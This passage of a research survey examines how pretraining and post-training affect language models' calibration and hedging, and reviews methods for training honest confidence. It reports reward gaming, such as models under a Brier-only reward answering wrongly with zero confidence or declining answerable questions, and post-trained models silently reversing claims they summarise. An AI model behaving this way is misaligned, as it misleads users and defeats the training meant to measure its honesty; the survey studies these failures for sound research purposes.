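The rival explanation assumes that base models start out well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect this. Let E be the set of plausible but false outputs, and let A be all the outputs to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. These outputs have a total probability p(A) in the training distribution and p̂(A) in the model. Now multiply the model's probabilities for everything in A by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the training loss is

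dL/ds = p̂(A) − p(A).

If the model gives these outputs a total probability of 0.8 when the correct figure is 0.7, the slope is 0.1, so making s slightly smaller would reduce the loss. Training should therefore close the gap if the model can learn such a simple adjustment.

As mentioned earlier, fitting a model to text still leads to errors. With V as the set of valid outputs, Kalai and colleagues prove that

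error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

Suppose a statement drawn from an equal mixture of valid and false ones is labeled valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The misclassification rate is how often that label would be wrong. It is high for a birthday that never appeared in training, because the model can't distinguish the correct date from the 364 wrong ones. To avoid errors on such questions, the model would have to make the last term large, for instance by writing "I don't know" far more often than people do in the training text.

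Calibration in this proof means agreement with the training text. The proof assumes that this text is free of errors, so it doesn't account for the problem with drug X. If 90 of 100 passages state the claim about the drug without the "may" that the evidence requires, a model that matches them is well calibrated to the text but overstates the evidence.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether calibration extends to the meaning of whole answers. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was unreliable for instruction-tuned models, and for base models that reasoned step by step before answering. They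 propose that a model can adjust its confidence during training only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer, and that long reasoning makes this prediction difficult.

A model can be well calibrated without writing a hedge. Suppose someone asks a base model about the drug X trial 100 times. It writes "The trial enrolled 40 adults" 60 times, "The trial enrolled 60 adults" 30 times and "The trial enrolled 400 adults" 10 times. If answers it gives 60 percent of the time are right 60 percent of the time, the model is well calibrated. But a user normally sees only one of these answers, and none of them is hedged. On the faithfulness measure of Yona and colleagues, the most common answer would score only 0.6.

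A base model's uncertainty appears in the variation between its answers, but each answer is worded like the writing of authors who knew the size of the trial. The model can therefore be well calibrated and still write overconfident prose.

### Base and post-trained models in 2026

Researchers often summarise calibration by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses this measure to compare six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The post-trained models were run both with and without the chat format, to separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

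The average gap was about 6 percentage points for the base models, 19 for the post-trained models without the chat format and 22 with it. Accuracy rose by only about 5 points in total. The increase in the gap varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap rose from 6 to 11 points, and for Gemma 3 4B from 6 to 42. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also found overconfidence after instruction tuning in models tuned on different instruction datasets.

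These results concern the probabilities models give to answer options. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) also asked models to state the probability that their chosen answer was correct. The table shows its results before and after instruction tuning. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (equal shares).

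| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | School science | 81% → 82% | 50% → 60% | 0.24 → 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 72% → 72% | 60% → 69% | 0.43 → 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Common sense | 85% → 83% | 27% → 39% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | School science | 80% → 83% | 77% → 94% | 0.22 → 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60% → 60% | 85% → 92% | 0.68 → 0.33 |
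| Mistral-7B | Common sense | 57% → 69% | 48% → 92% | 0.74 → 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School science | 82% → 82% | 49% → 90% | 0.19 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 64% → 68% | 48% → 92% | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Common sense | 71% → 76% | 47% → 91% | 0.36 → 0.22 |

After tuning, stated confidence was higher and entropy was lower in every row, usually with little gain in accuracy. Stated confidence then exceeded accuracy in all six rows for Mistral and Llama but remained below it in all three for Qwen. Before tuning, it was below accuracy in eight of the nine rows, which counts against the idea that pretraining alone makes models overstate their confidence. This evidence is limited because when a base model writes "50%", the number may not reflect its knowledge at all.

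The low starting point also explains why the calibration of stated confidence improved in six of the nine rows, even though the calibration of the models' probabilities worsened in all nine. Other studies found that the calibration of stated confidence worsened too. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to rate all four options for each question. Three of those options are always wrong, so a general rise in confidence hurt calibration more than it would have if models had rated only their chosen answer.

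That can't explain the results in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where 30 models rated only their own answers. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 19 points for base models and 29 for instruction-tuned ones. However, the base models first saw two worked examples, and the study also found that the confidence scores in such examples can change the scores models give.

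Zhang and colleagues also found that stated and internal confidence were only weakly correlated on individual questions (0.135 on average). Both were often high in instruction-tuned models, which left little variation to distinguish sure answers from guesses. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-trained models gave identical answers confidence ratings 16 to 27 points higher, on average, when the prompt presented the answers as the model's own instead of the user's.

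Question format may also matter. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions were generally worse calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but some measures of calibration improved when models answered general-knowledge questions in their own words. Most research in this area uses multiple-choice tests, so it could exaggerate how much instruction tuning harms calibration in ordinary use.

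Post-training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of questions, grouped them by shared pairs of words, and counted how often all ten fell into one group. The share of questions where this happened was 1 percent for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5 percent for the post-trained version. In a different family of models, it was 0 percent for the base model, 1.5 percent after instruction tuning and 4 percent after DPO. It was only 0.5 percent for Tülu 3, which also went through DPO, so the details of the training matter. Because the method groups answers by shared word pairs, it partly measures similarity of wording.

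Overconfidence is harder to detect when a model's answers vary less. If an assistant gives the same wrong size for the drug X trial every time, a measure based on repeated answers will rate it as fully confident and count its unhedged sentence as faithful. The base model in the earlier example gave different numbers, so the same measure would pick up its uncertainty. Post-training could therefore replace a mismatch between wording and confidence with one between confidence and accuracy, without changing the sentence the user reads.

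These studies only partly agree about which stage is responsible. Zhou and colleagues found that boosters became more common than hedges after RLHF, and Liu attributes most of the loss of variety to DPO. But the "instruction-tuned" models in several other comparisons are finished releases that may also have had preference training, so we can't assume their results are due to instruction tuning alone.

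### Markers in the instruction data

Instruction tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so assistants should also pick up habits from the example replies. Ulmer and colleagues looked for epistemic markers in 10,000 examples from each of four public instruction datasets. Boosters outnumbered hedges in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. But in every dataset except Aya, most markers were neutral or too ambiguous to classify, so classifying them could change the balance.

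These counts also leave out replies that contain no marker. A dataset could have more hedges than boosters and still teach a model to answer almost everything with a plain statement. To test how hedges in the data affect a model's behaviour, researchers would need to train the same base model on versions of the replies that differ only in their hedges.

Post-training does not remove the ability to hedge. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions while having them play different roles. In a neutral setting, some models expressed no uncertainty, and most of the others used either words or numbers to express it, but not both. When a model played a citizen addressing a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. The questions were the same, so the change reflects a social convention rather than what the model knew. An assistant's usual lack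 of hedges may be a default style that a different setting can override.

### When post-training softens a claim

Post-training makes models weaken some claims from a source text, so it does not simply make them more assertive. For example, a user might ask only for a summary of a document which reports that a large study has confirmed that drug X cures diabetes. A model might write that the document "claims" this, which weakens the original statement, or that the study found no such effect, which contradicts it.

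*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair had the same structure and presented their claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agreed with what models generally treat as true and the other contradicted it. A language model judged whether each summary was faithful to its document, and a summary that added a clearly separate disclaimer could still count as faithful. For each model, the researchers subtracted the percentage of faithful summaries for the contradicting claims from the percentage for the agreeing ones.

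Every post-trained model had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Gaps were close to zero for political and moral questions, on which the models had no confident belief. The overall gap grew sharply with preference training. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, it was 4.2 points after instruction tuning and 31.2 after DPO.

Most of these failures were not hedges. On documents about sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, the share of Tülu 3's summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent after DPO, while the share that only weakened it rose from 2.3 to 4.9 percent. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, however, hedging was the most common failure and silent reversals were almost absent. Seven models summarised between 37 and 46 percent of these posts unfaithfully. Zahraei and colleagues suggest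 that claims in informal posts are stated less forcefully, so models soften them instead of reversing them.

This softening is the opposite of what most models did when rewriting ordinary scientific findings, which they made sound more certain. But the real posts had no accurate counterparts for comparison, so some of the hedging could be routine variation in wording. Softening can also make a summary more accurate but less faithful to its source, so the standards for overclaiming conflict here again.

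Zahraei and colleagues tested whether safety training was a cause by repeating the post-training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without the safety examples. This made its summaries of disputed claims in sensitive documents more faithful, by 2.2 points after instruction tuning and 7.5 points after DPO. The overall gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, partly because faithfulness on factual and mathematical documents declined slightly. Safety training therefore explains part of the effect on sensitive subjects but little of the overall effect.

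The choice of post-training can change the gap a lot. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant had a gap of 7.2 points, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 had a gap of 23.2 points. Both come from the same base model, so pretraining can't explain the difference.

### What the comparisons can assign to pretraining

Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it shows what post-training adds, but it can't show tendencies that both models share. If both stated the claim about drug X without a hedge in nine out of ten health articles, the comparison would show no change, even if pretraining had caused all the missing hedges. The studies above mostly measure answers to test questions, and none counts how often base models leave hedges and caveats out of ordinary prose.

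The evidence is therefore strongest that post-training causes the loss of calibration in answer probabilities, the rise in stated confidence and the shift from hedges to boosters. It can't rule out pretraining as the source of plain, unqualified statements, which readers in the trivia game trusted about as much as emphatic ones. The two influences may also interact. If a base model gives "lowers" a probability of 90 percent and "may lower" 10 percent, a small change from preference training is enough to make the hedge disappear. The same change would be less likely to eliminate the hedge in a base model that had learned to use the two equally often.

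Base models also no longer reflect only what people write on the web. Some developers add machine-written question-and-answer pages to pretraining, as described earlier, and the models that write those pages have usually been post-trained. A base model could learn an assistant's plain style from these pages before its own post-training begins.

A useful first test would be to give a base model and the assistant trained from it the same half-written articles to continue, then count the hedges and caveats attached to each claim. If the base model left out as many as the assistant did, post-training could not fully explain the omissions.

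## Training models to match their hedges to their confidence

If post-training can make hedges rarer, it can also bring them back, but attaching them to the right claims is difficult. A model that hedges every claim can be as poorly calibrated as one that hedges none. Suppose a model writes equally often about well-known drugs, where 90 percent of its claims are right, and obscure ones, where 30 percent are, so that it is right 60 percent of the time overall. If it never hedges, readers take every claim as certain and overestimate its accuracy by 40 percentage points. If it begins every claim with a hedge that readers take to mean 20 percent, they underestimate its accuracy by 40 points.

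A model that is right 60 percent of the time could pass a calibration test by giving every claim the same hedge, one that readers take to mean 60 percent. But readers still couldn't tell which claims to look up. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is stated with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that uses the same hedge everywhere scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

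Early methods aimed to match a model's wording to how often it was right. Mielke and colleagues trained a separate program to predict whether a chatbot's answer would be correct, then steered the chatbot towards wording that fitted the prediction. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) finetuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, for example as "61%", with its measured accuracy as the target. Band and colleagues extended the idea to long texts by finetuning a model on summaries of its own sampled answers, then using reinforcement learning to bring its hedges closer to how often its claims were right.

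### Hedges based on a model's own disagreement

*Faithful Uncertainty Tuning*, a method from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, needs no questions with known answers, because it matches hedges to the model's own confidence. It has five steps:

1. An assistant answers each of 5,654 trivia questions ten times. The researchers sample without favouring likely tokens, so each answer appears about as often as the model's probabilities imply.
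2. For each answer, a classifier checks which of the other nine contradict it. The share that don't is the answer's confidence.
3. A fixed scale, drawn from research on how people interpret such words, converts the confidence into one of nine hedges.
4. Another language model works the hedge into the answer, as in "It is likely that the trial enrolled 40 adults". A cheaper version adds a short sentence such as "It is likely" at the end.
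5. The assistant trains on all the hedged answers with the next-token loss.

Suppose the assistant gives three different answers when asked how many people took part in the drug X trial.

| Answer | Times given | Other answers that agree | Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 adults | 6 | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | Likely |
| 60 adults | 3 | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | Unlikely |
| 400 adults | 1 | 0 of 9 | 0 | Impossible |

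All ten answers stay in the training data, so the assistant should keep giving each one about as often as before. Keeping only the most common answer would also have trained it to be more confident in that answer.

The table shows the results for OLMo 2 13B, an open model. Each cell gives the faithfulness score, then the share of responses that contained the correct answer. The score averages the earlier faithfulness measure over groups of responses with similar confidence, weighting each group equally.

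| Version | PopQA (source of training questions) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52; 23.6% | 0.53; 44.7% | 0.53; 66.1% |
| Original, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58; 24.9% | 0.60; 48.0% | 0.59; 69.2% |
| Trained, hedge inside the answer | 0.78; 21.9% | 0.76; 41.4% | 0.77; 65.7% |
| Trained, hedge at the end | 0.73; 23.1% | 0.74; 41.1% | 0.74; 64.9% |

Training lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.6 points. To see whether it had changed the models' answers, the researchers grouped sampled answers by meaning and measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If training lowered the probability of "40 adults" from 0.6 to 0.5 and raised the probability of "60 adults" from 0.3 to 0.4, the distance would be 0.1. The trained models stayed very close to the original, and adding the hedge at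 the end changed the answers less than rewording the prompt did.

The gain in faithfulness is harder to interpret. The researchers treat 0.5 as the score for hedges unrelated to confidence, which is right for a model that always sounds certain. But if a model called every claim "possible", with a decisiveness of 0.5, and its confidence ranged evenly from 0 to 1, the two would differ by only 0.25 on average. The model would score 0.75, almost as high as the trained model. A variant that predicted confidence as a number scored highest, at 0.81 on PopQA, although almost all its estimates lay between 0.1 and 0.7.

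Individual answers provide better evidence. The model that put hedges inside its answers used the whole scale, yet only 50 of its 932 PopQA answers scored below 0.5. Hedges chosen at random from the same scale would probably have produced more scores that low. The model's hedges also varied between different answers to the same question, so it wasn't just learning to be cautious about certain topics.

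However, this model labeled 54 percent of its own PopQA answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". That wording is odd, because an answer that no other sample repeats may be a poor guess but isn't necessarily impossible. A scale running from "highly improbable" to "definite" scored slightly better, at 0.80, so the problem is easy to fix.

Repeated answers can't reveal an error that a model makes every time, so this method would teach the model to call such an error certain. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 100 trivia questions with three further samples from the same model. All three samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight. These numbers are small, but they show why it is risky to call an answer certain based on agreement alone.

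Smaller models may also be hard to train to express such confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a preregistered attempt with Gemma 3 4B failed, but that the training worked after an unplanned change.

### Training on human-like hedges

A fixed scale of nine hedges covers few of the ways people express doubt. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on more varied wording. They asked it 200 difficult questions ten times each and used the disagreement among its answers to assign each question one of five confidence levels. Four commercial models then wrote sentences for each level, using phrases such as "I'm pretty sure" or "My best guess is". This produced 8,000 question–answer pairs for finetuning.

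To score the results, Tao and colleagues trained a small model to estimate how confident a sentence sounds to people. The table compares that estimate with accuracy. The gap excludes refusals, while the discrimination score includes them as zero confidence.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA: gap | SimpleQA: discrimination | NQ-Open: gap | NQ-Open: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8 points | 0.48 | 44.0 points | 0.50 |
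| Original, asked to hedge when unsure | 71.5 points | 0.66 | 40.7 points | 0.57 |
| Finetuned | 75.5 points | 0.58 | 28.4 points | 0.73 |

Finetuning helped a lot on NQ-Open but little on SimpleQA, where a simple instruction did better. Because the gap excludes refusals, some of the gain could have come from the model declining to answer questions it would have got wrong.

The training data are also flawed, because the published prompt for writing the sentences supplied the correct answer and asked for it at every confidence level except outright refusal. If Qwen3-8B didn't know how many people took part in the drug X trial, its training sentence might still read "Maybe it was 40". Every hedged answer in such data is correct, although a hedge is supposed to signal that the answer may be wrong. The data also train the model to state facts it doesn't know. *Faithful Uncertainty Tuning* avoids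 both problems by adding hedges to the model's own answers.

The human ratings have limits too. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of how confident sentences sounded, then discarded those far from the average of their most careful raters, leaving 12,762. They acknowledge that readers could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30 or 70 percent confidence, so training can only match a hedge to an average reader's interpretation.

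### Adjusting the hedges in a finished answer

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and edits what it writes. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, begin with an estimate of confidence, which can come from the wording of the answer, the probabilities of its tokens or agreement among 20 samples. They represent it as a range of values, to allow for differences between readers. They then correct its average μ with

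μ′ = σ(w · log(μ / (1 − μ)) + b),

where σ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. The values of w and b come from questions with known answers.

Suppose "Drug X lowers blood pressure" sounds 95 percent certain, and past errors give w = 0.5 and b = −1. The corrected confidence is 62 percent. The system then searches a list for five hedges that readers should interpret as roughly that confident, and a language model uses them to rewrite the sentence, perhaps as "Drug X probably lowers blood pressure".

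Across five models, starting from agreement among samples worked best. It reduced the average calibration error of the wording by 50 percent on MMLU, 59 percent on reading-comprehension questions and 45 percent on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Corrections fitted on one of these sets also reduced the error on the other two, by 30 to 62 percent.

But three language models, rather than human readers, rated both the hedges on the list and the finished answers, so the system may partly have learned to suit those models. Yeh and colleagues did check the models against the human ratings that Tao and colleagues collected.

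### Weakening a claim until it is safe

A writer who isn't sure that a trial enrolled 40 people can write "probably 40" or "fewer than 100". *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a way to automate the second option. The method samples 100 answers to a question, groups them by meaning and starts with the largest group. It then adds the groups closest in meaning to form larger and larger sets. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that should cover every answer inside it and none outside. If the answers for the drug X trial were 40, 45, 60 and 400, the claims might be "40 adults", "40 to 45 adults" and "fewer than 100 adults".

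The remaining choice is λ, the share of the sampled answers that a claim must cover. For each value of λ, the method uses questions with known answers to test the hypothesis that the error rate R(λ) is above a chosen limit ε. It keeps only values for which it can reject that hypothesis, which gives the guarantee

P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the accepted risk that the test questions were misleading. This is a conformal guarantee, which means that it holds without assumptions about how the model works, as long as new questions come from the same source as the test questions. It limits the error rate over many questions, so it doesn't say how likely any one answer is to be right.

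A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born and first answered "Kiev", which was wrong. A broader answer, a city in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong, but "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right. When its answers were broad enough, the model got more SimpleQA questions right than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2 percent with specific answers. But the broader answers were less informative, according to a separate measure of information.

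The process takes many samples and several calls to a large model, so Jiang and colleagues also finetuned the Llama model on 3,770 of the rewrites. When the finetuned model rewrote claims from biographies, asking for higher confidence produced more accurate claims. Before finetuning, the model didn't follow these requests consistently.

Making a claim less specific in this sense is different from removing details. "Drug X lowered blood pressure in at least one trial" is weaker than the trial's own finding and therefore safer. "Drug X lowers blood pressure" has fewer details but is a stronger claim, so a system that shortened sentences until they sounded general would overgeneralize more.

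### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

The right-or-wrong grading described earlier gives a model no reason to report its confidence accurately. A Brier penalty does. If a model states confidence q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when its answer is right and q² when it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the claim that the drug X trial had 40 participants. If it states 0.6, its average penalty is 0.24. If it states 0.95, the penalty rises to 0.24 + 0.35² = 0.3625. Stating 0.25 gives the same penalty, because understating confidence is penalized as much as overstating it by the same amount.

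If training uses only this penalty, a model can avoid it entirely by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by adding one point for a correct answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

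If developers double the penalty, the average reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A model then earns more reward by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence than by honestly attempting a hard question. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions about a set of paragraphs, with relevant paragraphs removed for some questions.

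| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |

When the reward was badly balanced, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. A user may want that response when the model can't answer a question, but the model also gave it for questions it could have answered.

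Tan and colleagues connect these rewards to an idea from Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model should then answer only if its confidence is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 60 percent sure expects to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering and should abstain. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up such rewards over a range of thresholds never makes a deliberately wrong answer score better. The balanced Brier reward is one of these combinations. Others penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, which might suit medical advice.

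Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with and without the Brier penalty. The gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Version | Training task: accuracy | Training task: gap | Six other tasks: accuracy | Six other tasks: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
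| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

This is good evidence that a reward can improve calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers only prompted the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its gap on the training task was still 34 points. But calibration remained much worse on unfamiliar tasks, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

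The base model was already very overconfident, but Proskurina and colleagues found that the same model stated too little confidence on exam questions. A base model's stated confidence seems to depend heavily on the questions and on how researchers ask for it.

These rewards train a model to state numbers, which a system must still convert into words. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) comes closer to rewarding the wording itself, with a special marker that a model can add when it is unsure. A correct answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer loses 2 points without it and scores 0 with it. Apart from an extra penalty for overusing the marker, adding it pays when

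3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p),

that is, when the model's chance of being right is below about 57 percent. An earlier version of the reward set this point at 20 percent, and the model then marked 61 percent of its errors instead of 76 percent.

Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the marker, used it in 58 percent of its answers. Its unmarked answers were right 66 percent of the time and its marked ones 33 percent. The marker therefore carried useful information, but about a third of the unmarked answers were still wrong. The marker also has only two levels, so it doesn't show the difference between a reasonable guess and a wild one.

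### Whether trained hedges can be trusted

A model could learn to produce hedges in the right proportions without learning when they apply. Xia and colleagues found weak signs of this in one model. They suggest that larger models may be more prone to it because they pick up patterns of style more easily.

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers to several kinds of question, including some about plausible but invented things, such as a syndrome that doesn't exist. The models were most confident in their fabrications. Their stated confidence was worse than chance at distinguishing accurate answers from fabricated ones, with discrimination scores between 0.28 and 0.36.

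Meyer and colleagues found almost the opposite on ordinary trivia. After they corrected errors in the benchmark, two models' stated confidence had discrimination scores of 0.96 and 0.94. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. A model may recognise that it barely remembers a real fact and still fail to notice that a question assumes something false. Even on trivia, 4 to 9 percent of answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8 when the researchers asked for confidence in the same answer with an equivalent prompt.

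Mason and Anand also argue that rewards can't teach honesty where nobody can check the answers. If a supervisor can't tell a real finding about drug X from an invented one, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't teach the model to treat them differently. This is a serious problem for obscure claims, where hedges matter most. But a model might still learn from questions with known answers and apply the lesson elsewhere. The smaller gap that Damani and colleagues found on other tasks suggests this happens to some extent, although those tasks also had checkable answers.

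A hedge also needs to mean the same thing in different settings, but Liu and Cohan found that its meaning can shift a lot between tasks. When they used a marker's average confidence on one set of questions to predict the model's confidence on others, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16 for questions of the same kind and 0.12 to 0.29 for other kinds. For example, if "probably" goes with a confidence of 0.7 on trivia, it could easily go with 0.5 on medical questions.

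They also tried a prompt that tells a model to consult its own uncertainty, which earlier work had found to improve hedging by human standards. The prompt made the average confidence behind different markers more similar, so the choice between "possibly" and "probably" revealed less about the model's internal confidence. Answers whose wording poorly matched the model's confidence were concentrated among the markers that went with high confidence. A model may use these markers out of habit and use the others only when it is uncertain.

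Liu and Cohan tested ordinary assistants, so their results don't show whether training on hedges would solve the problem. The faithfulness scores for *Faithful Uncertainty Tuning* held up on two other sets of questions, but all three sets ask for short facts. A stronger test would train a model on trivia and then measure how well its hedges match its confidence when it writes about medicine, law and science.

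### Keeping the caveats of a source

All these methods teach a model to express its own uncertainty or how often it is right. Preserving the uncertainty in a source is a different skill, and the same training could make a model worse at it. Suppose a user asks for a paraphrase of the trial's sentence, "In 40 adults, drug X may lower blood pressure". If all ten samples read "Drug X lowers blood pressure", none contradicts another, so their confidence is 1. *Faithful Uncertainty Tuning* would then produce the training example "It is certain that drug X lowers blood pressure", which overstates the source even more than the samples do.

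A reward for correctness could miss the same error. If a grader checks only whether drug X lowers blood pressure, it may accept the sentence without its caveat. Damani and colleagues' training task required models to notice missing evidence, because the researchers had removed relevant paragraphs from some questions. But it rewarded models for confidence that matched the accuracy of their answers, not for keeping their wording faithful to a source.

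Training a model to keep caveats requires pairs of texts, each with a source and a rewrite that preserves the source's certainty and scope. *Possible or Definite?* states the goal clearly for clinical summaries, instructing the model not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones. This instruction is a prompt, however, and Belem and colleagues found that models given such instructions still made many changes in certainty.

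The method of comparing a source with its rewrite could also produce training data. A developer could sample several summaries of each trial report, have a judge compare their certainty with the source's, and train the model to prefer the closest match. The scope of the claims would need a separate check, since this judge considers only certainty. The judge would also make mistakes, and the model might learn to exploit them.

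A model could exploit such a reward by copying the report word for word, which would preserve every hedge and caveat, just as a model trained with only a Brier penalty can avoid the penalty by answering wrongly with zero confidence. Developers would also have to reward summaries for being short and easy to read, and the balance between the two rewards would determine which caveats the model keeps.
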